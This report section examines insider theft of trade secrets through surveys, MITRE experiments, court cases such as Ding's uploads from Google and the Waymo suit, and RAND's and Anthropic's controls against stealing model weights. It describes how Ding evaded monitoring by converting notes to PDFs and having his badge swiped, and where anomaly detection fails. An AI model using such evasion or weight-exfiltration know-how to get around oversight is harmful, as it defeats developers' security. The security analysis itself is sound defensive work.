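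Refusing to explain code to a colleague is still some distance from theft, because the employee has not copied the code or broken the law, and the code stays with the employer. Felt ownership can also make people more careful with data. *Internal motivators for the protection of organizational data* links employees' sense of ownership over their organisation's data to a stronger intention to protect it. The step from entitlement to the desire to steal is therefore much less well supported than the steps that lead to entitlement.

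### Employees who admit taking data

There are surveys on whether employees take information when they leave, but all the figures below come from companies that sell security products and benefit when employers worry about departing staff.

Tessian, an email security company, found that 40% of US employees had taken data with them when they left a job, according to BetaNews' *40 percent of employees take data with them when leaving a job*. Asked why, 58% said the data would help them in their new job, and 53% said they believed a document belonged to them because they had worked on it. The second answer closely matches CERT's idea of entitlement, and it came from people who were not defending themselves in court.

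A further 40% said they took data to make money, whereas CERT found that very few thieves meant to sell what they took. Some respondents may have meant a better salary or commission from old clients. Tessian also reports in *Why Taking Your Work With You When You Leave a Company* (Webb, 2022) that 45% of IT security leaders had seen more data loss incidents over the past year, when unusually many people were changing jobs.

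An older Ponemon Institute survey, which Symantec paid for, covered 945 adults who had lost or left a job in 2008. More than 59% had kept company data, according to eWeek's *Survey: Axed Employees Often Walk Out with Corporate Data*. That is about 560 people, nearly six times the number of Economic Espionage Act prosecutions Searle counted in the United States from 1996 to 2008.

Most of what these people kept was far less valuable than a secret design. Email lists were the most common item (65%), followed by non-financial business information (45%). But many of them knew that taking data was against the rules, as did CERT's thieves who had signed IP agreements. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *New Study Highlights Data Losses from Employee Turnover* (2009), 79% admitted that they had broken company rules, and 67% said they had used a former employer's confidential information to help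 them get a new job.

The survey also supports CERT's view that dissatisfaction contributes to theft, because disgruntled and dismissed employees were more likely to take data. About 60% of those who kept data had an unfavourable view of the company, while a third of CERT's Entitled Independents had expressed dissatisfaction.

Other surveys asked what people would do, which is weaker evidence. The software firm SailPoint asked more than 3,500 workers in Britain and the United States, and about half said they would take some company property, according to ITPro's *Departing employees target data rather than stationery*. In a survey by the security firm Imperva, reported by Personnel Today, 70% planned to take something when they left. More than half claimed to own the data personally, whether they imagined changing jobs (59%) or being dismissed (53%).

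Even people who have taken nothing often think employees own part of their work. In another Symantec survey, 44% of respondents believed a developer has some ownership of the source code he writes for a company, and 42% saw nothing wrong with reusing it elsewhere without permission, according to eWeek's *Half of Ex-Employees Walk Off with Corporate Data*.

Vendors may have inflated these figures with loose questions, since "taking data" could mean keeping a few phone numbers. But if the true rate of taking were 10%, it would still dwarf the number of prosecutions. A belief this common cannot pick out the rare employee who takes something critical. Bayes' rule shows how little it helps:

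P(serious thief | feels entitled) = P(serious thief) × P(feels entitled | serious thief) / P(feels entitled)

Suppose, using Symantec's figure, that 44% of all employees feel entitled to their work. Even if every serious thief felt that way, knowing that an employee feels entitled would multiply the probability that he is a serious thief by only 1/0.44, or about 2.3. If one employee in 10,000 is a serious thief, the probability would rise to about one in 4,400. If instead 60% of serious thieves felt entitled, matching the share of Entitled Independents who met at least one of CERT's conditions for entitlement, the multiplier would fall to about 1.4. Entitlement may therefore be part of the reason a thief stole and still be almost useless for identifying him beforehand.

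### Staff who played the thief

Watching what people do with files may work better than asking how they feel about them. Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, set up an experiment that included a comparison group, which CERT had lacked. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) gives preliminary results, and *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes the design more fully.

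The researchers recruited 61 MITRE employees and randomly assigned each to one of two roles. Both roles asked participants to imagine they had fallen on hard times. In the malicious role, the employee had accepted a better-paid job that required him to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, he was researching a topic for a prestigious team and could win a promotion. Each participant had ten hours over seven days to search MITRE's intranet and the internet on a monitored laptop, then handed in the findings on a CD.

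Researchers can easily tell some participants to behave maliciously, but telling the others not to would reveal the purpose of the experiment. The researchers therefore said that they were testing software against keystroke logging, which let them get consent to monitor everyone without revealing the real reason. The person running the sessions did not know the hypotheses either, and the researchers dropped a few participants who had guessed them.

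The malicious group handed in an average of 375 megabytes each, compared with 69 for the benign group. The malicious users ran more searches, downloaded whatever they could find on the topic and tended to keep whole documents, an approach Caputo and colleagues call "grab and go". The benign users gathered less material and spent time organising it.

Malicious users also split the work into more sessions and opened search engines' stored copies of pages, apparently to avoid the monitoring. CERT found explicit deception in only 22% of its Entitled Independents. The instructions may explain the difference, since the participants knew that someone was monitoring the laptop and that they were playing a wrongdoer.

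The experiment is better evidence about access and a new job than about entitlement, because the malicious users behaved differently even though the researchers had given them no reason to feel that the contract information was theirs. The results also point to a problem for anyone guarding ideas rather than files, since a thief who reads widely and condenses a secret method into one page of notes would look like a benign user.

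Averages can also mislead, because a few people who copied everything could produce most of a fivefold gap. The study used a dedicated laptop, so the researchers could not see how theft looks when someone mixes it with normal work.

A larger experiment in 2021 dealt with that problem. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes how 150 employees searched for, collected and sent out sensitive information on a live corporate network. One group believed they were serving a government customer, and another was sending the material to a competitor. A third group also had the competitor scenario, but its members were experts in cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded each person's activity during the week of the task and the weeks before and after it.

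MITRE reports finding useful combinations of warning signs but gives no figures for how well they separated the groups. It also found that anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour, did not help, and neither did data loss prevention software, which tries to stop confidential material leaving a network. Some employers in CERT's cases noticed huge downloads, but those thieves may have been easier to detect than most.

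### Whether recruits find it hard to withdraw

In CERT's loop R4, the sunk cost effect keeps a recruit committed to the plan. Money or effort that people cannot recover often influences what they do next, although in theory it should not.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip for the same weekend. Although they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more, 33 of 61 chose the expensive one. In another test, students played the president of an airline company deciding whether to build a plane when a rival already had a better one. When the company had spent 90% of the budget, 41 of 48 voted to finish, but only 10 of 60 voted to begin when it had spent nothing. Some of those who voted to finish may have liked completing something that was nearly done, which could also apply to a recruit with one folder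 left to copy.

In a field experiment by Arkes and Blumer, a university theatre sold season tickets to its first 60 buyers at randomly ordered prices. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in each of the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The early result is shaky because Arkes and Blumer used a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided test, neither early difference would be significant at the 5% level.

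One explanation comes from prospect theory, in which each extra loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss of *x* feels like −√*x*. A football fan expects pleasure worth 4 from a game, but going through a blizzard to see it is a loss of 16, which feels like −4. If his ticket was free, he is indifferent about going. If he paid 9 for it, staying at home feels like −√9, or −3, while going feels like 4 − √(16 + 9), or −1, so he goes. Similarly, a recruit who has already lost months of evenings may feel the risk of one more delivery less keenly.

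A related experiment has replicated poorly. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw found that business students who felt responsible for a failed investment put more money into it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) repeated the study with 365 participants and found no such effect. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. These results are a reason for caution about the claim that people get trapped by their own past choices, but they do not refute the simpler ski and theatre findings, because Staw's experiment concerns personal responsibility for a failure.

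*Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic and Krettenauer, 2025) used scenarios in which going ahead would be wrong, which none of those experiments did. The study gave 310 people short scenarios, such as having a cinema ticket and then remembering a promise to help a friend. Participants rated how likely they were to go ahead, from 0 to 100. A large past investment raised the rating by 9.4 points when going ahead was merely unappealing, but by only 4.3 points when it was dishonest or unfair. Making the action dishonest or unfair cut the average rating by 25 points, from 46 to 21. If recruits reasoned like this, moral objections would reduce their willingness to continue with a plot much more than sunk costs would increase it.

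But a recruit who has already sent documents has done something wrong, not just spent money, and past wrongdoing seems to change how people judge the next step. Hamzagic and Krettenauer describe an experiment from *Wronging past rights* in which people considered evicting residents to finish a motorway. They were more willing to do it, and judged it more acceptable, if they had already evicted others for the same project. This scenario is closer to the position of CERT's recruits, and it makes R4 more believable than the ski trips do.

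The sunk cost effect may still be the wrong explanation for why recruits stay. A sunk cost, by definition, has no bearing on what happens next, whereas a recruit's first theft exposes him to prison and to blackmail by the leader. If he continues because he fears these consequences, experiments with cinema tickets cannot measure how strongly they influence him. An employer can do little about the time he has already put in, but it might reduce his fear by promising leniency to anyone who reports a plot early.

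### The problem of rare thefts

Moore and colleagues warn that low base rates will always make it hard to study insiders before they steal. If researchers followed 945 departing employees, as many as Ponemon surveyed, and none committed a serious theft, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 945, or about 0.3%. At that rate, nine or ten employees in a company of 3,000 would go on to commit a serious theft.

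The rarity of theft also makes alerts less reliable in a workplace than in an experiment. Suppose an alert flags 90% of malicious users and 5% of benign ones. About 95% of its flags would be correct in an experiment where half the participants are malicious, but fewer than 2% would be correct in a workplace where one employee in a thousand is stealing.

The stakes in these studies were also lower. MITRE's volunteers risked nothing, and most people who admit to keeping an email list have never had to decide whether to risk prison for a secret worth millions. People who would take that risk may differ from the average employee in ways that a general employee survey would miss.

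The experiments also provide little evidence about Ambitious Leaders, because MITRE's participants did not need accomplices. Researchers could give each participant access to only part of the target and count how many recruit a colleague, trick one or give up. The setup would be artificial, but it would directly test CERT's claim that divided access forces a thief to find help.

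## Court records of thefts from AI and technology companies

Court records cover far fewer people than surveys do, but they contain the dates, messages and file counts needed to follow a theft from beginning to end. Their reliability depends on who is making each claim. An indictment sets out what prosecutors hope to prove, and a company's lawsuit gives its own account of events. A verdict or a guilty plea establishes at least some of the facts.

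### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. When prosecutors charged him, Google described him as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). He worked on software that helped graphics chips run AI programs efficiently in Google's data centres. This work gave him authorised access to confidential information about the machines and the software that managed them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He had signed an agreement to keep such information secret, retain no copies when he left and do no competing work.

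Ding was looking for a job in China well before the first theft that prosecutors alleged. The Wire China reported from the trial that he began exchanging messages with a Chinese recruiter in August 2020, and that the recruiter later introduced him to six companies with little success. In spring 2022 Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, asked to speak to him, and they talked in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files to his personal Google account. In June, Rongshu formally offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month.

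In CERT's model, a job offer usually prompts an insider who wants to take information to act. Ding seems to have started a little earlier, when he had a promising conversation but no formal offer.

That August, Yuan messaged Ding about Google's internal library of documents and asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about it. Yuan also asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. US law draws a similar line between trade secrets and lawfully developed skill. But Ding was still working for Google, and he had already uploaded hundreds of its documents.

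Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there for Rongshu. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). He left Rongshu in late April 2023. By 30 May he was running his own venture, Zhisuan, and had applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests in new companies. In November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, with a slide proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

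Reports of how much he took differ because some count everything he copied and others count only the alleged trade secrets. Prosecutors said he took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They alleged that 105 of those documents, with 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* are therefore about a sixth of the total. Prosecutors also gave two end dates for the uploads, 2 May 2023 in the indictment and April 2023 after the trial.

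The trade secrets described Google's specialised AI chips, the systems built from them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. Ding was not charged with taking any model's weights.

His lawyers said he had made notes to remember his own work and never used, sold or passed on the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. The defence also argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. According to the indictment, Google restricted the secrets to staff whose jobs related to them. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of espionage for each of seven categories of trade secret.

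### How Google missed the uploads

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the company's monitoring software relied on, such as a document's author and the folder it came from. The software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, so a few hundred ordinary-looking PDFs were easy to overlook.

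In early December 2023, Google noticed 66 files going to another of Ding's personal accounts. Some contained information about Google employees, so the investigators suspected that he might be changing jobs and planning to poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential information he held, and the investigator closed the case.

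Google already had evidence that contradicted him. Three weeks later, its staff searched his older network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The investigator could have found them on 8 December by looking further back.

According to the indictment, Google's systems were designed to raise an alert if an employee's door badge and network connection were in different places. Ding had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office on three days while he was in China. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy.

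In late December, Google received a tip from someone outside its security team about Ding's presentation in Beijing, suspended his access and searched his records. Ding had resigned on 26 December and held a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January. Like some of the thieves in CERT's collection, he gave himself away by promoting a new business in public.

Ding's case also shows a weakness in the 60-day review of departing staff that Moore, McIntire and colleagues proposed. Their estimate uses the last known theft before an insider leaves. Ding's last known upload from Google's network came 34 days before his final day, so he would count as someone the review could catch. But the uploads for which the jury convicted him had ended about eight months before he left. A search of his last 60 days would have missed them all and found only the 66 files that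 Google had already asked him about.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

The dispute over the espionage counts was about timing. Ding uploaded the trade secrets between May 2022 and spring 2023, but most of the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the last four months of 2023. In those months, he met a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed state bodies as prospective customers and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme, promising in his application to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

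At a hearing on the convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria said it was "very hard" to conclude from what Ding did in September or October that he had this intent in April. A prosecutor replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had been planning since May 2022 to work with Chinese state bodies. The government also relied on Ding's download of the files from his cloud account to his own laptop in December 2023, by which time he clearly had state customers in mind.

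Chhabria questioned whether the download was part of the same crime, since the theft was already complete. He also thought prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

In June 2026 the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and the company he was forming with a business partner in China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, writing in an order quoted by MLex that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government.

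An insider who steals first and looks for a state customer later may therefore be guilty of theft but not of espionage. Prosecutors might avoid this problem by charging a later download or transfer as a separate offence, if they can prove what the thief intended by then.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

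In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). They were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds and a firm owned by one of those funds. The sanctions prohibit Americans from making significant investments in the entities but do not freeze their property. The law behind the sanctions covers foreign parties that take part in, support or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the department could impose them even though the espionage counts had failed.

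These sanctions are weak evidence that MiraclePlus was an accomplice. At trial, prosecutors presented it as one of the organisations Ding had deceived. They said he gave it a false reference, using an email account he had set up in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met. The jury did not have to decide what MiraclePlus knew.

### Why CERT could have called Ding a leader

Ding would be an Ambitious Leader under CERT's 2011 rule because he meant to benefit a foreign company, which CERT treated as implicit recruitment. He would probably be one under the 2013 rule too, because Rongshu's chairman had approached him through a recruiter and offered him a salary. If CERT's analysts had looked only at Zhisuan, they might have classed him as an Entitled Independent, because he himself founded that company and approached MiraclePlus.

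No colleague is known to have helped him steal anything. A Google spokesperson said he acted alone, according to The Standard's *Ex Googler charged by US with espionage to boost AI in China*. The intern who swiped his badge helped conceal his absence, but she testified he had not told her he was raising money for a start-up. She also said employees often swiped badges for one another after Google told staff to return to the office.

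Ding may have considered recruiting colleagues. In January 2023 Yuan asked Ding which "core people" he could bring into their team, and Ding said he would think about it. The files that Google noticed that December included employee information, which he could also have used for recruiting. But hiring colleagues is legal, and there is no evidence that he asked any of them to bring documents.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which fits poorly with a class that CERT distinguishes by its planning. CERT would probably still have recorded Ding as a planner, because its analysts noted whether an insider had planned for more than a month, and he began uploading files 19 months before he resigned. By that measure, a disorganised scheme that lasted long enough would be recorded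 the same way as a carefully organised one.

Some of his deceptions were elaborate. Besides inventing the reference, he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to phone the supposed vice-president. It is unclear whether the call took place. Much of this effort went into misleading an investor about his credentials. It did not help him take documents from Google, which he could do alone with a standard laptop.

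There is some evidence that Ding felt a sense of entitlement, but it is mixed. His slides in Beijing included the claim that "we" had developed Google's platform. When FBI agents questioned him, he said that he took confidential notes "only for my career". The jury never heard this because the agents had not read him his rights. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding had not created the technology he took. He had worked on some of the systems involved, so he may have felt that part of the material was his. But a wish to appear more expert than he was would explain his behaviour equally well.

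He most resembles a lone insider who collects material in the hope that a foreign company or investor will reward him. CERT's two labels obscure this, because "Ambitious Leader" suggests that he had a group inside Google, which nobody has found, and "Entitled Independent" suggests that he stole the material hurriedly in his last weeks there.

### Anthony Levandowski, Waymo and Uber

Anthony Levandowski had a much stronger claim to have created what he took. He was one of the first engineers on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought later that year. Several of his former colleagues joined him.

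Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files on 11 December 2015, met Uber executives before resigning, and told colleagues he planned to "replicate" Waymo's technology at a competitor. It also alleged that other employees who left for Otto had taken files. Waymo said its suspicions grew when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. IDEXX had discovered Caryn Camp's thefts through a similar accident. In 2018 Uber settled the case for shares worth about $245 million.

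Prosecutors charged Levandowski alone, with 33 counts of trade secret theft or attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a document that tracked the project's progress. Prosecutors called his conduct "brazen and shocking", and in August 2020 the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (Rosenblatt, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*, 2020). He also had to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). The judge let him delay his prison term because of the pandemic. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it, but the pardon did not show that his admission was false.

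A researcher who coded this case from the guilty plea would record one man taking one document from his own project, while one using Waymo's complaint would record a leader who planned a new company, took colleagues with him and may have had accomplices. CERT's classification of a case could easily have depended on which documents its analysts found.

Even if Waymo's allegations are all true, Levandowski did not need his colleagues to reach the 14,000 files, because he had access to them himself. He probably wanted the engineers for their skills. Restricting who can open files would not remove this reason for recruiting, which differs from the one in CERT's hypothesis about divided access.

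The case also fits poorly with the part of CERT's model in which an employer refuses a request and the employee becomes dissatisfied. Google had paid Levandowski about $120 million for his work on the project, so a refused raise is an implausible explanation, though he may still have been frustrated with the project's pace or direction.

His large download came 47 days before he resigned. Hanley's 30-day alert would have missed it, while a 60-day review would have included it.

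### Xuechen Li and xAI's case against OpenAI

The best-known dispute between AI developers over departing staff involves xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on Grok. Except where a court ruling is mentioned, this account comes from xAI's complaint.

According to xAI, Li sold about $7 million of its shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files from his work laptop on 25 July. He resigned three days later. xAI says he renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying, and later admitted in writing to taking company material. It says it discovered the copying while reviewing its security logs.

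In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order prevents possible harm while a case continues, so it is not a finding that he stole trade secrets.

If xAI's account is accurate, Li matches the Entitled Independent in most respects, because he acted alone and took material from his own area of work just before moving to a competitor. The alleged concealment does not fit CERT's description of a thief who feels so entitled that he sees no need to hide. The complaint does not establish how he felt about the files.

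xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that its rival was hiring xAI's staff as part of a campaign to obtain trade secrets. The complaint covered Li and other former employees, including a second engineer whom xAI accused of taking source code. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and called the case part of a pattern of harassment by Musk. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by people who left, without alleging facts that showed misconduct by OpenAI.

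A competitor that wants experienced AI engineers will naturally approach several people at the same company. If some of them take files when they leave, the result can look like a theft coordinated by an Ambitious Leader, even if each person acted alone. To show that the competitor led them, the former employer would need evidence that it asked for the material, or at least that it knew of the theft and encouraged it.

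CERT's 2011 collection would have excluded both lawsuits because they are civil cases. Most thefts from AI developers that reach a court may do so through civil suits like these, since a company can sue without persuading a prosecutor to act.

### Micron's engineers and a Chinese chip maker

The theft of memory-chip designs from the American company Micron is a clearer example of a leader with recruits. Stephen Chen had been president of Micron's subsidiary in Taiwan. In 2015 he joined UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, where he helped arrange an agreement with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. Under the agreement, UMC would develop technology for making memory chips, and Jinhua would pay for the work and manufacture the chips in China.

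UMC then hired engineers from Chen's old company, including J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who both brought confidential Micron information. Wang had downloaded more than 900 files before he left, and UMC used some of the information in its development work. Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017, and US prosecutors announced charges against the two companies and the three men in 2018.

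UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of trade secret theft and agreed to pay a $60 million fine. In return, prosecutors dropped the more serious charges against it, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Jinhua, the Chinese state-owned company accused of conspiring in the theft, went to trial without a jury. In February 2024 a federal judge acquitted it of all charges because the government had not proved its case.

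The case supports one part of CERT's account of access. After Chen left Micron, he could no longer open its files, so anyone at UMC who wanted them needed someone who still worked at Micron or had recently left. But Chen lost access because he changed jobs, not because Micron had carefully divided information among its staff. An AI researcher who moved to a rival and later wanted a former employer's latest method would be in the same position, however freely that employer had shared information internally.

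### Comparing the cases by feature

The table applies the features in CERT's models to these four cases. The entries for Li are xAI's allegations.

| | Ding | Levandowski | Li | Chen, Ho and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part in creating the material | Worked on some of the systems; prosecutors said he did not create the technology | Early engineer on the project | Helped to develop Grok | Not established |
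| Access | Authorised through his job | Authorised through his job | Authorised through his job | Wang copied files while at Micron; Chen had already left |
| Planning | Uploads began 19 months before he resigned | Alleged large download 47 days before he resigned | Copying three days before he resigned | UMC hired the three men over several months |
| Accomplices | No colleague known to have helped him steal; a business partner in China | Colleagues joined his company; prosecutors charged only him | None alleged in the suit against him | Former colleagues at UMC |
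| Beneficiary | Himself and his Chinese start-up | Himself and Uber | Himself and, xAI alleges, OpenAI | UMC; prosecutors failed to prove Jinhua's part |
| Departure | Resigned with a one-way ticket booked | Left to found a company | Left for a competitor | Left for a foreign company |
| Discovery | Tip about a public presentation | Supplier's misdirected email added to suspicions | Review of security logs | Search by Taiwanese investigators confirmed it |

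Access is the clearest common feature of these cases. Ding, Levandowski, Li and Wang could all open the files they took or allegedly took, as could most of the thieves in CERT's collection. All four also had a new job or business in prospect. Entitlement is as hard to score from these records as it was from CERT's files.

On the present evidence, only the Micron case fits the Ambitious Leader well. Levandowski might also fit, if Waymo was right about the colleagues who followed him. These four cases cannot show how common Ambitious Leaders are, because they were chosen for being well known, and a scheme that involves a billion-dollar company is more likely to become well known than one engineer's downloads.

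### The alleged recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026), OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

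Those facts do not establish a motive. A person might record executives to help a competitor or a government, to collect evidence for a workplace dispute, or to expose something to the press. The public record does not show whether anyone else was involved either, so assigning the engineer to either of CERT's patterns would be a guess.

DiMolfetta and Croxton report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026) that researchers see the case as a reason for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would have to cover rooms as well as files. If the accusation is true, the target was conversation, and software that watches for large downloads would not have detected the bugging.

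### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

As of early December 2026, no public case shows an employee stealing weights that the developer of a leading AI model keeps private. Ding took designs for the machines that train models. xAI's allegations concern confidential files and source code, and no court has found that Li or OpenAI took Grok's weights.

The nearest example is the leak of a language model made by the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked the model.

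The person who leaked Miqu worked for a business partner with authorised access, so CERT might count the leaker as an insider, but he or she resembles neither an Entitled Independent nor an Ambitious Leader. Mensch mentioned no new job, payment or accomplice, and posting the weights publicly gave every competitor the same benefit. An employer looking for someone about to resign, or for a group planning to start a company, would have had no reason to suspect this person.

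The leak is also weak evidence about how a theft from inside a frontier developer would happen. Mensch described Miqu as an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed fairly openly. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely to make the file smaller. Mistral had already given the weights to a customer, so the employee did not have to get them out of Mistral's systems. Similarly, in 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

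The lack of a public case might mean that nobody has stolen such weights, which are harder for an employee to take than a folder of documents. It might also mean that a developer failed to notice a theft or handled one privately, as many employers do. A frontier developer would have an extra reason to stay silent, because admitting the theft would reveal that a copy exists.

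## Security assessments of taking model weights

No employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, so the best evidence is what security specialists expect and what AI developers say they guard against. Specialists agree that insiders are a serious threat, but they disagree about how many people a developer can safely trust with the weights. That number largely determines whether a thief could act alone.

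### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 report, RAND lists 38 ways someone might obtain a model's weights. Many involve breaking into computers, but others involve burglary, compromising suppliers, or bribing or extorting staff. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in real operations, usually against organisations other than AI developers.

RAND then sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and describes the security a developer would need to stop each group.

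| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The developer gives access only to relevant groups of staff and logs it |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Outside the threat model |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and insiders | Few people have access, and several must approve any full copy |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Stricter vetting and some monitoring of people with direct access |
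| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Even authorised staff enter the storage site only under supervision |

RAND leaves insiders out of Level 2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level. A company could encrypt its weights, guard its data centres and update its software promptly, and still have little protection against its own researchers.

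At level 3, staff work with the weights through software that makes them hard to copy. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own programs on the weights, with a strict limit on how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. If the rules worked as intended, no employee could take the weights alone.

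Such rules would slow down research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives researchers full access to the weights. A developer at level 3 would have to replace or restrict that software.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to restrict access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests that better software for working with weights would ease the conflict, because researchers could do more without being able to copy them.

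RAND's limits on how many people can copy a model are informed judgements. Nobody has measured how much safer a model is when 20 people can copy it than when 50 can. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats, and it offers its security levels as a rough guide.

### What developers promise about insiders

The AI company Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that the large size of the files makes them harder to steal.

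These protections belong to a security standard that covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic distinguishes the two by their access to the systems that process weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has no access, even temporary, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. A highly skilled programmer who cannot request access would therefore be basic.

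The standard therefore does not cover the people best placed to steal the weights. The need for a second person's approval should still hinder them, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". But it had widened the exclusion in the same month it introduced the protections. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" before 14 May 2025.

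Anthropic's plans had become more ambitious by 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans to collect records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Its safety roadmap sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for this. The company describes the roadmap's targets as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

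This monitoring could help against both of CERT's patterns, since it might detect a lone employee's unusual activity or a group's messages. But it might not, since anomaly detection did not help in MITRE's 2021 experiment. AI that can read the content of the records may do better, but Anthropic has not published results that would show whether it does.

At RAND's level 5, a developer would keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted such networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. For now, a developer is more likely to rely on approvals and monitoring.

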